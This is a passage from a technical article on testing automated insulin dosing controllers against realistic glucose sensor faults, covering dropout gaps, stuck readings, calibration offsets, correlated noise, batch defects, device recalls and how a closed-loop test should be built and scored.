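*A Markov Model of Gap Occurrence in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data* (Vettoretti, Drecogna and colleagues, 2023) counts such gaps in data from a 2016–2017 trial of the G6. The count covers 172 sensors worn by adults and 205 worn by children and adolescents, all of which lasted at least nine days. The adult sensors had 229 gaps, an average of 1.3 each, and the children's had 484, an average of 2.4. Gaps most often lasted 25 minutes in adults and 30 in children, and the longest were about 95 and 120 minutes. They were more common on the day of insertion and most common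 near the end of the sensor's life.

The gaps were spread unevenly, which those averages don't show. About 65% of adult sensors had no gap, and most of the others had one. The rest, fewer than 30 sensors, must therefore have had about seven or more gaps each.

The simplest model of dropout is an on-off process with two states. While the sensor is working, each next reading has a probability $\alpha$ of being missing. Once a gap has started, it continues to the next reading with probability $\beta$, so the probability that exactly $k$ readings are missing is

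$$P(d = k) = \beta^{k-1}(1-\beta).$$

To simulate this, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each reading and compares it with $\alpha$ or $\beta$. For adults, the researchers estimated $\alpha$ at 0.000465 and $\beta$ at 0.708. These values produce about the right total number of gaps but distribute them too evenly. Fewer than 30% of the simulated sensors had no gaps, less than half the share among real sensors, and the gaps did not become more frequent towards the end.

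The researchers' best model has six states. Two describe a working sensor, one for sensors that have never had a gap and one for sensors that have. The other four describe the gap, so that its chance of continuing can change as it gets longer. Multiplying the published probabilities for adults by the 288 readings in a day gives these rates:

| Day of wear | Expected gaps per day, no earlier gap | Expected gaps per day, after an earlier gap |
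|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.90 |

On day 10, a sensor with an earlier gap has about 15 times the gap rate of a sensor without one. The two-state model would almost never produce a sensor that has two gaps a day, and a controller that handles one gap per sensor may still fail on such a sensor.

Vettoretti and colleagues fitted the models to data from 121 adult sensors and compared 100 simulated data sets with the other 51 sensors. Because they ran 100 comparisons, they rejected a model only when the p-value was below 0.0005. At that threshold, a statistical test rejected the two-state model's number of gaps per sensor in all 100 comparisons and the six-state model's in 12. The six-state model's median p-value was 0.019, so it would have failed more than half of the comparisons at the usual threshold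 of 0.05. It is clearly the best of the four models they tried, but it still produces too few sensors with exactly one gap.

The published values also give different average gap lengths for the two models. In the two-state model, the average gap has 3.4 missing readings. In the six-state model, a gap continues with probability 0.855 after each of the first three missing readings and 0.727 after that, which gives an average of 4.9. Both sets of values come from the same gaps, and the estimation formulas should make the averages nearly equal. Anyone planning to use either model should first compare its gap lengths with real recordings.

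Clinical trials can also underestimate long gaps. In CGM data from T1DEXI, a study of exercise in people with type 1 diabetes, gaps of more than 50 readings made up 6% of all gaps but 43% of the missing data. At one reading every five minutes, 50 readings is more than four hours, twice the longest gap in the G6 trial. Stored data can hide short gaps too, because some CGMs store readings during a lost connection and send them afterwards. The downloaded record then looks complete, even though the controller had to dose without those readings.

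### Gaps that depend on glucose

The models above assume that glucose has no effect on when a gap begins. *Biases in Glucose Metrics Are Directly Related to Low Coverage* (Cichosz, Hartvig and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Among more than 97,000 people, incomplete CGM data was associated with biased summaries of a person's glucose. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself.

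An association like this can arise in more than one way. A sensor might fail more often at high glucose, or people who often take their sensor off might also have higher glucose. Only the first would require a gap rate that changes with glucose from one reading to the next. A tester can include both glucose and time of day with a formula such as

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_0 + c_1 n_t + c_2 x_t)}},$$

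where $\alpha_t$ is the probability that a gap starts at time $t$, $n_t$ is 1 at night and 0 during the day, and $x_t$ is true glucose. If $c_2$ is positive, gaps become more likely as glucose rises.

Estimating $c_2$ requires knowing glucose near and during the gaps, which a second sensor on the same person can measure. In the G6 trial, 36 adults and 73 children or adolescents wore two sensors, so this kind of data already exists.

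Filling the gaps with a straight line before fitting would introduce another error. *The Stationarity Bias* (2026) tested gap-filling methods by applying patterns of missing data from clinical trials to complete recordings, so that the hidden values were known. Straight lines worked best while glucose was stable. After meals and during low glucose, they badly distorted the shape of the curve, and the average error did not reveal how much. The choice of dose also matters most during those periods.

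A defect in a commercial dosing system shows why controller tests should include gaps in sensor readings. In February 2025, the pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care told some users to turn off automatic dosing immediately because of a fault in version 7.9 of its pump software. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the software miscalculated the glucose trend across a gap if the reading at either end was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA lists only 85 pumps in the recall. A simulation without gaps would not have exposed the defect, however much random noise it included, because the defect required both a gap and a high reading.

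### Pressure on the sensor

When a person lies on a CGM, pressure can reduce the flow of blood and fluid through the tissue around it. The sensor then reads too low until the person moves. A controller that receives 72 mg/dL when true glucose is 120 will reduce or stop insulin unnecessarily. But it cannot ignore every sudden drop in readings at night, because sometimes glucose really is falling.

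Vettoretti and colleagues report no frequency or duration for these artefacts, so a test has to treat both as unknown. An on-off process can represent the artefacts if it is more likely to start at night and multiplies the reading by a factor below 1 while it is on. For example, a tester might assume one event every five nights, each lasting half an hour on average. With 96 readings in an eight-hour night, the chance of starting is about 0.002 per reading, and the chance of continuing to the next reading is 0.83. A gradual fall and recovery would be more realistic than a sudden step, since fluid in the tissue takes time to move.

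These numbers are assumptions, so the tester should vary them and report the rate and depth at which the controller starts to fail. Pressure can also cause gaps if the sensor's software detects the anomaly and withholds the readings. Adding a full set of pressure events to a gap model fitted on real data could therefore count some events twice.

### Stuck readings

A stuck sensor keeps reporting an old value. The cause can be a fault in the electronics, or software that repeats the last reading when no new one arrives. The diabetes testbed in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes the second kind.

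Stuck readings can be more dangerous than gaps of the same length because the controller receives no signal that data are missing. If true glucose falls by 2 mg/dL per minute, the stuck reading is 60 mg/dL too high after half an hour, but the controller still receives a steady value and may keep dosing insulin.

A tester can model a stuck sensor with the same on-off process as dropout, but repeat the last good value instead of deleting readings. The length of the fault matters more than the value at which the sensor sticks, because the error keeps growing as glucose moves away from that value.

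Developers can look for stuck readings in stored data without a reference measurement. With the median noise of the G6 model and perfectly steady glucose, a reading has about a one in nine chance of rounding to the same whole number as the last, so an hour of identical readings would be extremely unlikely by chance. Readings at 40 or 400 mg/dL are an exception, because the sensor can correctly stay at its limit for a long time. Shorter runs are harder to classify, and this search will miss a sensor that sticks for only ten minutes.

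### Sensors that stop early

The G6 gap study started with 488 sensors, of which 133 (27%) stopped working before their ten days were over. That is a large share for a fault that neither G6 model includes. Vettoretti and colleagues attribute these failures to damage that a sensor probably cannot recover from, and they left the failures out to concentrate on temporary gaps. From their counts, 28% of the children's sensors and 15% of the adults' did not last nine days.

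A constant risk of about 3.2% per day would reproduce the overall share. This is the easiest model to use, but the risk may not be constant, because temporary gaps became more frequent late in a sensor's life. A better model would use the recorded day of each failure, separately for adults and children. The trial is nearly ten years old, so the rate for a current sensor could be quite different.

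When a sensor fails early, the controller has no glucose readings until the user inserts a new one and it has warmed up. The new sensor also has its own calibration error. If the old one read 10% low and the new one reads 10% high, a constant glucose of 150 mg/dL appears to rise from 135 to 165. A program that simulates a replacement therefore has to draw a complete new set of sensor parameters, or the test will omit this jump.

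### Interfering substances

A CGM measures an electric current produced by a reaction with glucose. Other substances can also react at the electrode, and the sensor counts the extra current as glucose. The best-known example is acetaminophen (paracetamol), a common drug for pain and fever.

The G6 gap study excluded people who used acetaminophen. The recordings used to fit the G6 error model appear to come from the same trial, since Dexcom supplied both sets and 36 adults wore two sensors in each. The fitted parameters therefore probably don't reflect the drug's effect on the sensor. Vettoretti and colleagues cite separate evidence that the G6 resists acetaminophen, so leaving the drug out may do little harm for that sensor. Leaving out another substance, or modeling another sensor without acetaminophen, would need its own evidence.

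To model interference, a tester can add a term to the reading,

$$y(t) = a(t)\,g(t) + b(t) + v(t) + \kappa\,c(t),$$

where $c(t)$ is the concentration of the substance in the body and $\kappa$ the error per unit of concentration. After one dose, the error rises as the body absorbs the drug and then fades over several hours. Someone who takes the drug four times a day has four such errors, with little time between them.

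How often acetaminophen affects a glucose sensor depends more on the patient than on the sensor. People take the drug when they are ill, and illness often raises glucose, so a realistic simulation would make the drug and the illness coincide. A simulation that draws them independently will rarely test the controller on a sick patient whose sensor is also affected.

### Learning faults from recordings

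Setting a separate rate for each fault becomes difficult when several occur together. The alternative is to learn them all from recordings. *Simulating realistic continuous glucose monitor time series* does this with four collections of CGM data from people with type 1 diabetes: OpenAPS (whose participants use home-built dosing systems), OhioT1DM, a randomised trial and a study of racial disparities.

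They also tested gaps and errors separately, comparing learned gaps with random dropout, and learned errors with Gaussian noise and an existing CGM error model. In most of these cases, the learned version brought forecasting performance closest to that on real data. Simulated data without realistic faults had made forecasting look easier than it was.

Comparing forecasting error on simulated and real data is a useful check, but a simulation with too many short gaps and too few long ones could still produce the right average error. For a controller test, developers would also need to compare the number, length and timing of simulated and real gaps, as the G6 gap study did.

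Recordings also contain only the faults that occurred during collection. A program that learns from four data sets can reproduce their ordinary gaps and errors, but it has no examples of a production defect that appeared later.

### Defects shared by a whole batch

On 24 November 2025, Abbott wrote to customers about certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that read lower than true glucose. According to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, these readings could lead people to eat too many carbohydrates or to skip or delay insulin. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. In February 2026, FDA classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category.

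A defect from a single production line affected about three million glucose sensors, according to iHeart's *Malfunctioning Glucose Monitors Linked To 7 Deaths, Over 700 Injuries* (2025). MedBound Times' *FDA Warns* (2025) reports that these sensors were in the United States, but the injury reports covered other countries too. Abbott said that only 57 of the 736 injuries in an earlier count were in the United States and that all seven deaths were elsewhere, according to Oman Observer's *Faulty glucose monitor sensors may be tied to 7 deaths*. Dividing the injuries by three million would therefore not give a meaningful rate. Abbott also estimated that people had already used about half of the affected sensors or let them expire.

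The FDA's notice describes the danger mainly in terms of people's decisions, but an automated controller could make the same mistake without human input. If a sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low, a true glucose of 180 mg/dL appears as 120, and the controller does not give more insulin. The notice does not specify the size or duration of the errors, so a tester cannot derive an error model from it. The tester can instead increase a constant negative error until the controller fails.

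Tandem's recall of its Mobi pump in November 2026 involved a different part of the loop. Some pumps raised false alarms for occlusions, blockages that stop insulin from flowing, and suspended delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of the agency's notice. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) confirms these figures and dates the FDA notice to 25 November.

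A test that changes only glucose readings cannot produce this fault, because the CGM may be working perfectly. The tester has to simulate the false alarm, the suspended insulin and the time until the user responds, which could be a minute during the day and several hours at night. Repeated alarms worsen the fault because each one stops delivery again.

### Why independent draws are not enough

The usual simulation draws a new set of errors for each virtual sensor, independently of the others. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of a serious defect and 10,000 people each wear one. On average, 100 people will have a defective sensor, and the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130.

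Suppose instead that everyone uses sensors from the same production lot, and one lot in 100 is completely defective. Each person's chance of having a defective sensor is still 1%, but either nobody has one or all 10,000 people do. The average outcome over many simulations is the same as before, so a report that gives only the average would not show the difference.

Real cases lie between these extremes. If $N$ people wear one sensor each, $p$ is the chance of a defect and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two sensors' defects, the variance of the number of defective sensors is

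$$N p(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho].$$

With the same 10,000 people and a $\rho$ of 0.01, the standard deviation rises from about 10 to 100. A weak correlation between sensors can therefore matter greatly when many people use the same product.

Shared defects also matter for a single person, because sensors from the same box often come from the same lot. If 1% of sensors are defective and defects are independent, the chance that three sensors in a row are defective is one in a million. If instead 1% of lots are entirely defective, the rest are entirely good, and all three sensors come from one lot, the chance is one in 100. The person could then have false readings for a month, long enough for a controller that adjusts itself over time to learn the wrong dose. Wearing two sensors from that lot would not provide an independent check.

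A simulation can represent this by drawing the lot first and the sensor second:

$$b_i = \mu + u_{\ell(i)} + s_i,$$

where $b_i$ is the offset of sensor $i$, $\mu$ the average offset, $u_{\ell(i)}$ the error shared by the whole lot and $s_i$ the sensor's own deviation. Every sensor from the same lot receives the same $u$. Estimating how much $u$ varies requires reference measurements from many lots, and a clinical trial may use only a few. A rare production defect will probably not be among them, so the tester should also add some values of $u$ well outside the fitted range.

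### When the product changes

A software defect can affect every device running the same version, even if the hardware comes from different factories. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* concerns an earlier Mobi problem, which the agency classified in November 2025. The pump's software could wrongly detect a motor failure and stop insulin delivery. Drawing different hardware errors for each pump would not represent a fault they all share.

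Software changes can also introduce faults into a product that previously worked. The FDA attributed the error in Tandem's gap calculations to a software design change. New software can improve readings too. Reprocessing the G4 recordings, for example, shortened their delay. In either case, the old error model may no longer describe the product.

Patients and their treatment change too. *Simulation of Health Time Series with Nonstationarity* describes how to learn such changes from real data and add them to a simulation. Adding these changes brought the performance of glucose forecasts on simulated data closer to their performance on real data. But the method needs recordings from before and after a change, and a new sensor version has none on the day it goes on sale. Until a developer has collected enough recordings, tests of the new version have to rely on assumed faults or on the old version's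 error model.

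## Why the timing of errors matters in a closed loop

The standard deviation of a sensor's errors describes how large they usually are, but not how long they last. A CGM reading that is 9 mg/dL too high for five minutes hardly changes the dose, but if the error lasts all week, the controller gives slightly too much insulin the whole time. A test with independent noise can therefore match the spread of a real sensor's errors and still be a poor guide to how the controller will perform with that sensor.

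### Two kinds of noise with the same spread

The noise model that Vettoretti and colleagues fitted to the G6, $v_k = \alpha_1 v_{k-1} + \alpha_2 v_{k-2} + w_k$, can show how large the difference is. Its median parameters are $\alpha_1 = 1.30$, $\alpha_2 = -0.42$ and $\sigma = 3.19$ mg/dL. The example is only illustrative, because there may be no sensor among the 79 with all three values.

Multiplying both sides of the equation by $v_{k-1}$ and averaging gives the correlation between neighbouring errors,

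$$\rho_1 = \frac{\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_2} = \frac{1.30}{1.42} \approx 0.92.$$

The correlations at longer distances follow from $\rho_h = \alpha_1\rho_{h-1} + \alpha_2\rho_{h-2}$, with $\rho_0 = 1$. They are 0.77, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.36 for errors 10, 15, 20 and 25 minutes apart. Multiplying the model's equation by $v_k$ instead gives the variance,

$$\gamma_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - \alpha_1\rho_1 - \alpha_2\rho_2} \approx 76.3,$$

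and its square root is the standard deviation, 8.7 mg/dL.

Now compare this with independent noise that also has a standard deviation of 8.7. A controller can use its readings in two simple ways: it can average several to estimate the glucose level, or subtract one from the next to estimate the trend. The average of $n$ errors has the variance

$$\frac{\gamma_0}{n^2}\left[n + 2\sum_{h=1}^{n-1}(n-h)\rho_h\right].$$

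For six readings, or half an hour, the variance of the average error is 58.6, which gives a standard deviation of 7.7 mg/dL. With independent noise, every $\rho_h$ is zero, so the variance is $\gamma_0/6$ and the standard deviation is only 3.6 mg/dL.

The difference between two consecutive errors has variance $2\gamma_0(1-\rho_1)$, so its standard deviation is 3.6 mg/dL for the G6 noise and 12.4 mg/dL for independent noise.

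| | Noise with the G6 medians | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one error | 8.7 mg/dL | 8.7 mg/dL |
| The same, averaged over 30 minutes | 7.7 mg/dL | 3.6 mg/dL |
| The same, averaged over an hour | 6.5 mg/dL | 2.5 mg/dL |
| Standard deviation of the change between neighbouring errors | 3.6 mg/dL | 12.4 mg/dL |
| Average time until the error changes sign | 38 minutes | 10 minutes |
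| False jumps of 10 mg/dL or more per day | 1 or 2 | about 120 |

Independent noise therefore tests the controller's handling of the level too mildly and its handling of the trend too harshly. This result does not depend much on the exact parameters. With the medians from the two-step fit, the total standard deviation is 7.9 mg/dL, and averaging over half an hour leaves 84% of it instead of 88%. If the noise were independent, the same averaging would leave 41%.

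Changing the standard deviation of the independent noise does not solve the problem. A standard deviation of 18.8 mg/dL would leave the same error in a half-hour average, but neighbouring readings would then jump by 26.5 mg/dL. Matching the jumps instead would require 2.5 mg/dL, which would make the half-hour average accurate to about 1 mg/dL.

### What a controller learns from the wrong noise

A proportional-integral-derivative controller bases part of the dose on how fast glucose is changing. In a test with independent noise, that part will react to jumps that a G6 would almost never produce. Giving it less weight would improve the test result but make the controller respond more slowly when glucose really falls.

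A neural network can make a similar mistake during training. Fox and colleagues' network receives 48 past readings and could learn to average them. Averaging the last six readings removes more than half of the error when the noise is independent, but only an eighth with the G6 noise. The average also lags glucose by about 12 minutes. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, this delay alone makes the average 25 mg/dL too high.

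Camerlingo and colleagues measured how much assuming independent noise worsens the smoothing of CGM data. They simulated 100 one-day glucose traces and added noise with the G6's median coefficients. The typical error of the noisy readings was 8.10 mg/dL. An older smoother that assumes independent noise reduced it only to 7.89, while their own program, which allows for correlated noise, reduced it to 6.28. The older smoother treated the slow part of the noise as real changes in glucose. In one trace, it estimated the variance of the noise's random part at 2.2 mg²/dL², when the true value was 13.3.

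The comparison favours the new program because the researchers gave it the same coefficients they had used to generate the noise. It also uses readings taken after the moment it is estimating, which a controller does not have. Even with these advantages, it removed only about a fifth of the error. Noise that rises and falls over half an hour looks much like real changes in glucose, so no filter can separate the two completely.

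More smoothing can also make the readings less accurate. In a second set of traces, where the noise level changed over time, the unfiltered error was 6.85 mg/dL. A strong conventional filter raised it to 8.93 mg/dL by flattening real changes in glucose, while a milder one lowered it to 6.15 mg/dL.

The usual description of a robustness test can omit the timing of errors. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* classes observation noise as a change in $p(o \mid s)$, the probability of an observation $o$ when the system is in state $s$. Independent errors, correlated errors and an offset drawn once per sensor can all have the same $p(o \mid s)$ if the tester pools readings from many sensors. To distinguish them, the tester has to include the sensor's offset and last two errors in the state. Anyone claiming robustness to "observation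 noise" should therefore specify how long the errors last as well as their size.

### How the loop passes errors on

So far, the calculation covers only the readings. What matters to the patient is how far the errors push true glucose from its target, and a deliberately simple loop can show this. Suppose that every five minutes the controller removes a fraction $K$ of the apparent distance to the target $r$, and that insulin works at once:

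$$x_{k+1} = x_k - K(y_k - r), \qquad y_k = x_k + e_k.$$

If $d_k = x_k - r$ is the true distance from the target, then

$$d_{k+1} = (1-K)\,d_k - K e_k.$$

Each error moves true glucose by $K$ times its size in the opposite direction, and the effect then fades. When positive and negative errors follow each other quickly, their effects mostly cancel. A constant error keeps moving true glucose in the same direction until $d = -e$, when the reading is on target but true glucose is off target by the full size of the error.

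The table gives the standard deviation of true glucose around the target for three kinds of error, each with a standard deviation of 8.7 mg/dL. For the offset, this is the spread between sensors.

| Error | $K = 0.1$ | $K = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 2.0 mg/dL | 0.9 mg/dL |
| Noise with the G6 medians | 5.2 mg/dL | 2.6 mg/dL |
| Offset that stays constant for each sensor | 8.7 mg/dL | 8.7 mg/dL |

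A more cautious controller reduces the effect of both kinds of noise. It responds more slowly to the offset but ends up just as far from the target.

The loop above leaves out some ways a brief error can do harm, because real insulin works over hours and a pump cannot take it back. If a large false reading triggers a full dose, the insulin keeps acting even after the next reading is correct. The numbers show only how the duration of an error changes its effect when everything else stays the same.

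### Calibration error

When glucose is steady, a G6 with gain $a$ and offset $b$ gives an average reading of $ax + b$. A controller that holds the average reading at a target $r$ therefore holds true glucose at

$$x = \frac{r - b}{a}.$$

This applies to both a formula and a neural network, as long as the controller brings the reading to its target. With a target of 120 mg/dL and the median offset of 6.35, true glucose ends up at about 132 if the sensor's initial gain is at the lower quartile (0.86), and at about 110 if it is at the upper quartile (1.03). The readings show 120 in both cases, so the controller appears to have reached its target exactly.

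The same error shifts the true glucose level at which an alarm sounds. An alarm set to 70 mg/dL would sound at 74 with the low-gain sensor and at 62 with the high-gain one. Half of the sensors had an initial gain outside these quartiles, so larger errors are not rare.

Averaging cannot remove a calibration error, because every reading contains it. Averaging a day of readings gives a precise estimate of $ax + b$, but many combinations of $a$, $b$ and $x$ produce the same number. To recover $x$, the controller needs information from a source other than that sensor.

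A fingerstick measurement provides a check on the sensor. Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, recommend recalibrating only if the sensor and the fingerstick differ by more than their accepted error margins. In that case, the user should take a second or even a third fingerstick, since the meter can be wrong too. They also advise calibrating only when glucose is stable and in the normal range, or at least warning the user of the risk. With a factory-calibrated sensor, this check happens only if the user chooses to do it.

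One fingerstick is not enough to find both the gain and the offset. The low-gain sensor above reads 120 when true glucose is 132. A perfect fingerstick would show that the reading is 12 too low, and a program might then add 12 to every later reading. At a true glucose of 60, the sensor reads 58, so this correction would raise the reading to 70 and make a dangerous low look almost normal. Multiplying by 132/120 instead would give 64, which is better but still too high. Finding $a$ and $b$ separately requires fingersticks at two or more clearly different glucose levels.

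The sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 8.7 mg/dL, so a single difference of 12 mg/dL between sensor and fingerstick could easily be noise. Averaging the sensor readings over half an hour around the fingerstick hardly helps, as the first table shows. Spacing out the fingersticks works better, because sensor errors an hour apart have a correlation of only about 0.04. Averaging four comparisons made at least an hour apart would reduce the sensor's contribution to the error to about 4.4 mg/dL, although the meter would add errors of its own.

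A second sensor on the same person also provides new information. At a true glucose of 120, sensors with gains of 0.86 and 1.03 read 110 and 130. The difference shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Blauw and colleagues note that averaging several sensors can reduce large errors, but can also bring an inaccurate sensor into the estimate. They suggest asking for a fingerstick when two sensors disagree.

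The controller's record of past doses also gives some evidence of sensor errors. If a patient suddenly needs much less insulin than usual to keep the reading at 120, the sensor may have started to read low. But exercise or recovery from illness can have the same effect, so the doses alone cannot show whether the sensor is wrong.

### A robot that follows its own mistake

Robots that learn by imitation have the same difficulty with persistent offsets. Malili studied this in the can task described earlier and in a nut assembly task. Some of the policies were plain neural networks that output the next 16 movements. The others were diffusion policies, which start with random movements and refine them in several steps.

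The human demonstrators moved the robot towards the object, so the robot's own position during a demonstration contains information about where the object is. A network trained on noisy object positions learns to use this information, which Malili calls the anchor. If $m$ is the position suggested by the anchor and $Y$ the noisy reading, the network acts on the estimate

$$\hat{W} = m + \alpha\,(Y - m),$$

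where $\alpha$ is the weight $V/(V + s^2)$ introduced earlier and $V$ is the variance of the anchor's error.

Malili first tried to calculate $V$ from the demonstrations but failed. A simple model of the data put the anchor's error near 30 mm and predicted that diffusion policies trained with 12 mm of noise on the nut task would keep 86% of their sensitivity to the reading, but they kept 23%. The diffusion policies behaved as if the anchor's error were about 7 mm, and the plain networks as if it were about 15 mm. The accurate predictions came only after Malili measured $V$ on a trained policy.

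An $\alpha$ of 0.25 appears to give useful protection against sensor error, since a reading that is 10 mm wrong shifts the estimate by only 2.5 mm. But Malili measured $\alpha$ in states from the human demonstrations, where a person who knew the object's true position was steering the robot.

When the policy steers, the robot's position shows only where the policy has been going. Suppose every reading is 10 mm too far to the left. Until the gripper touches something, the policy receives the same inputs as it would from a perfect sensor if the object really were 10 mm further left, so it must respond the same way. A policy that can follow a real shift in the object's position will follow this false one just as well, whatever its $\alpha$.

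The protection disappears as decisions accumulate. In a simplified calculation where the robot's position always reflects its latest estimate, the anchor moves with each decision, and after $k$ decisions the estimate has covered a fraction $1 - (1-\alpha)^k$ of the offset. With $\alpha = 0.25$, that is 25% after one decision, 76% after five and 94% after ten. The equation is the same as in the simple glucose loop, with $\alpha$ in place of $K$.

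To test the argument, Malili ran 24 noise-trained policies with a constant offset of 10 mm in either direction and recorded the gripper's position when it first began to close. Fifteen policies passed the checks set in advance, which required competence at the task and an $\alpha$ low enough to distinguish the two predictions. In all 15, the gripper shifted by more than $\alpha$ times the offset. Eight followed the offset fully by the criterion Malili had set, and the other seven followed it partly. For one of the seven, the 95% interval included its original $\alpha$.

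Malili wrote down the predictions and decision rules before collecting the data. The main prediction was that every policy would follow the offset fully. Seven followed it only partly, so the registered verdict is "mixed" for both types of network. Three of the seven were plain networks, and a later check explains their results fairly well. When Malili moved the real object instead of the reading, these networks followed it only 60 to 81% of the way. They were slow to respond to any change in the object's position, which is different from being protected against false readings. Nobody has done this check for the four diffusion policies, so some of them may have kept a little protection.

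Training with noise also made the diffusion policies worse at the can task. With perfect readings, policies trained without noise always succeeded, while those trained with 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise succeeded in 88%, 65% and 22% of attempts. The policies that responded least to a false reading in the demonstration states were thus the worst at the task. Even when Malili added 12 mm of independent noise to the readings, the noise-trained diffusion policies did no better on average than those trained without noise. On the nut task, however, noise training raised the plain networks' success rate by 17 to 30 percentage points.

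A policy needs several readings to tell fast noise from slow noise. With independent noise, giving diffusion policies four readings instead of one raised their sensitivity to the readings across all directions from 0.19 to 0.49, because an average of four is more reliable. With correlated noise of the same size, sensitivity rose only from 0.27 to 0.41. A plain network that received one reading at a time learned nearly the same sensitivity whether the noise changed at every step (0.60) or stayed constant for a whole demonstration (0.66).

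Malili ran the experiment in simulation, with synthetic Gaussian noise on the object's position and no camera images. Each configuration was trained with only two random seeds and each policy was tested in 30 to 60 episodes, so the success rates are uncertain. The argument about offsets applies beyond this experiment, because it depends only on the policy having no other source of information about the object. Contact with the object provides such information, much as a fingerstick provides a glucose reading independent of the CGM.

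### Noise and a constant shift on a robot hand

The robot hand in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* touches both parts from early in the task, so its joint angles carry some information about where the parts are. Its policy also has a memory and can combine readings over time. Training added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm to the object positions, drawn afresh at every step. It kept friction, mass and joint stiffness constant within each episode but never included a position error that lasted.

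On a task where the hand caps a marker, the policy scored 964 with 3 cm of Gaussian noise and 671, or 30% less, with a constant 3 cm shift added to the baseline noise. A policy that used only the hand's joint angles scored 338. The errors in the first two tests were similar in size. If the baseline noise was the 1 cm used in training, the total error in the shifted test was at most about 3.2 cm in each direction, compared with 3 cm in the first test. Most of the difference in score therefore comes from how long the error lasted.

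The marker policy with a 3 cm shift still did twice as well as the one without vision, but on the syringe task larger shifts made the policy do worse than it would have without vision. The harm from an offset therefore depends on how much information the controller can get from other sources.

On the real hand, the tracking software smooths each new position and rejects sudden jumps. When it loses track of an object, it can repeat the last accepted position for up to 120 frames, or four seconds at the camera's frame rate. This filtering removes much of the fast noise and leaves errors that last longer than those in training. Testers should therefore measure the errors that reach the controller after filtering.

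## How to build the test

The test needs a simulator that stores true glucose and the sensor's reading as separate numbers. One run covers the life of one sensor:

1. Choose a virtual patient and a schedule of meals, and set the starting glucose.
2. Draw a virtual sensor with a complete set of error parameters.
3. Compute the reading from true glucose by applying the delay, calibration error, noise and any fault, and limit it to the sensor's range.
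4. Give the reading to the controller, which chooses a dose.
5. Deliver the dose to the virtual patient, within the pump's limits, and advance true glucose by five minutes.
6. Save both true glucose and the reading, and return to step 3 until the sensor's life ends.
7. Score the run on true glucose.

*Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2022) describes a public program that runs this kind of loop with two patient simulators and two dosing algorithms. The program can also insert faults.

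In step 4, the errors have to reach everything the controller computes from the readings. The testbed in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives its controller 14 numbers, one of which is the trend between the last two CGM readings. If a tester corrupted the glucose value but computed the trend from true glucose, the controller would have information that no real system has.

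Step 7 is easy to get wrong. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control* (2026) computes time in range from CGM readings, although its simulator also computes true glucose. Clinical trials have to use readings because nobody knows the wearer's true glucose every five minutes. In a sensor test, using readings hides the harm that the test should find. A G6 with the upper-quartile gain of 1.03 and the median offset shows 73 mg/dL when true glucose is 65, so a score based on readings counts a low as time in range.

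Tests involving pumps also need to separate what actually happened from what was recorded. In one scenario in *DiabAgent* (2026), the sensor drifts while insulin leaks from the infusion set. The evaluator has access to the amount of insulin that reached the tissue, but the controller receives only the measurements and the device's records.

### Why a recording is not enough

Recordings are easier to get than a good simulator, and feeding a recording to a controller shows which doses it would give. Zhou and colleagues used data from a six-month trial in 168 people to compare their algorithms' doses with those of the pumps in the trial.

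Recorded glucose doesn't change when the new controller gives a different dose. Suppose the recording stays at 220 mg/dL for several hours, and the controller gives one more unit of insulin than the person received. If a unit lowers that person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, later readings should approach 170. The recording still shows 220, so the controller may dose again for a high that its first dose would have corrected. The effect of one dose can last for hours. *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* simulated one participant's day with 50% and 150% of the original lunch dose. The difference in glucose shrank over the afternoon but took until after dinner to nearly disappear.

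*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores for self-driving programs tested both on recordings and in an interactive simulator. Among seven programs, the one whose planned path stayed closest to the recorded human path had the second-lowest driving score in the simulator. The reported rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36, though the seven published pairs give about −0.14. Either value is too weak to be useful with so few programs. A score based on collisions, progress and other aspects of driving predicted simulator scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 among eight programs, but a very cautious program still fell from third place on the recordings to fifth in the simulator. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to the fact that a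 recording contains the situations the expert driver reached, while a program that makes mistakes will reach others.

Researchers can make a recording respond by adding a model of insulin. Screven, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, did this to compare two versions of the dosing algorithm in Trio, an open-source system. For each interval in a recording, they estimated the glucose change that insulin did not explain:

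$$\text{added glucose} = \Delta\text{glucose} + \text{active insulin} \times \text{insulin sensitivity}.$$

They then replayed the added glucose while each version's own doses acted on the simulated level. Both versions received the same trace, so an error in it affected both. The method has a serious flaw for sensor tests, however, because the added glucose includes the old sensor's errors, which the simulation treats as real glucose. It also assumes that insulin acts linearly, and Screven and colleagues warn that it cannot simulate a catastrophic failure of the algorithm.

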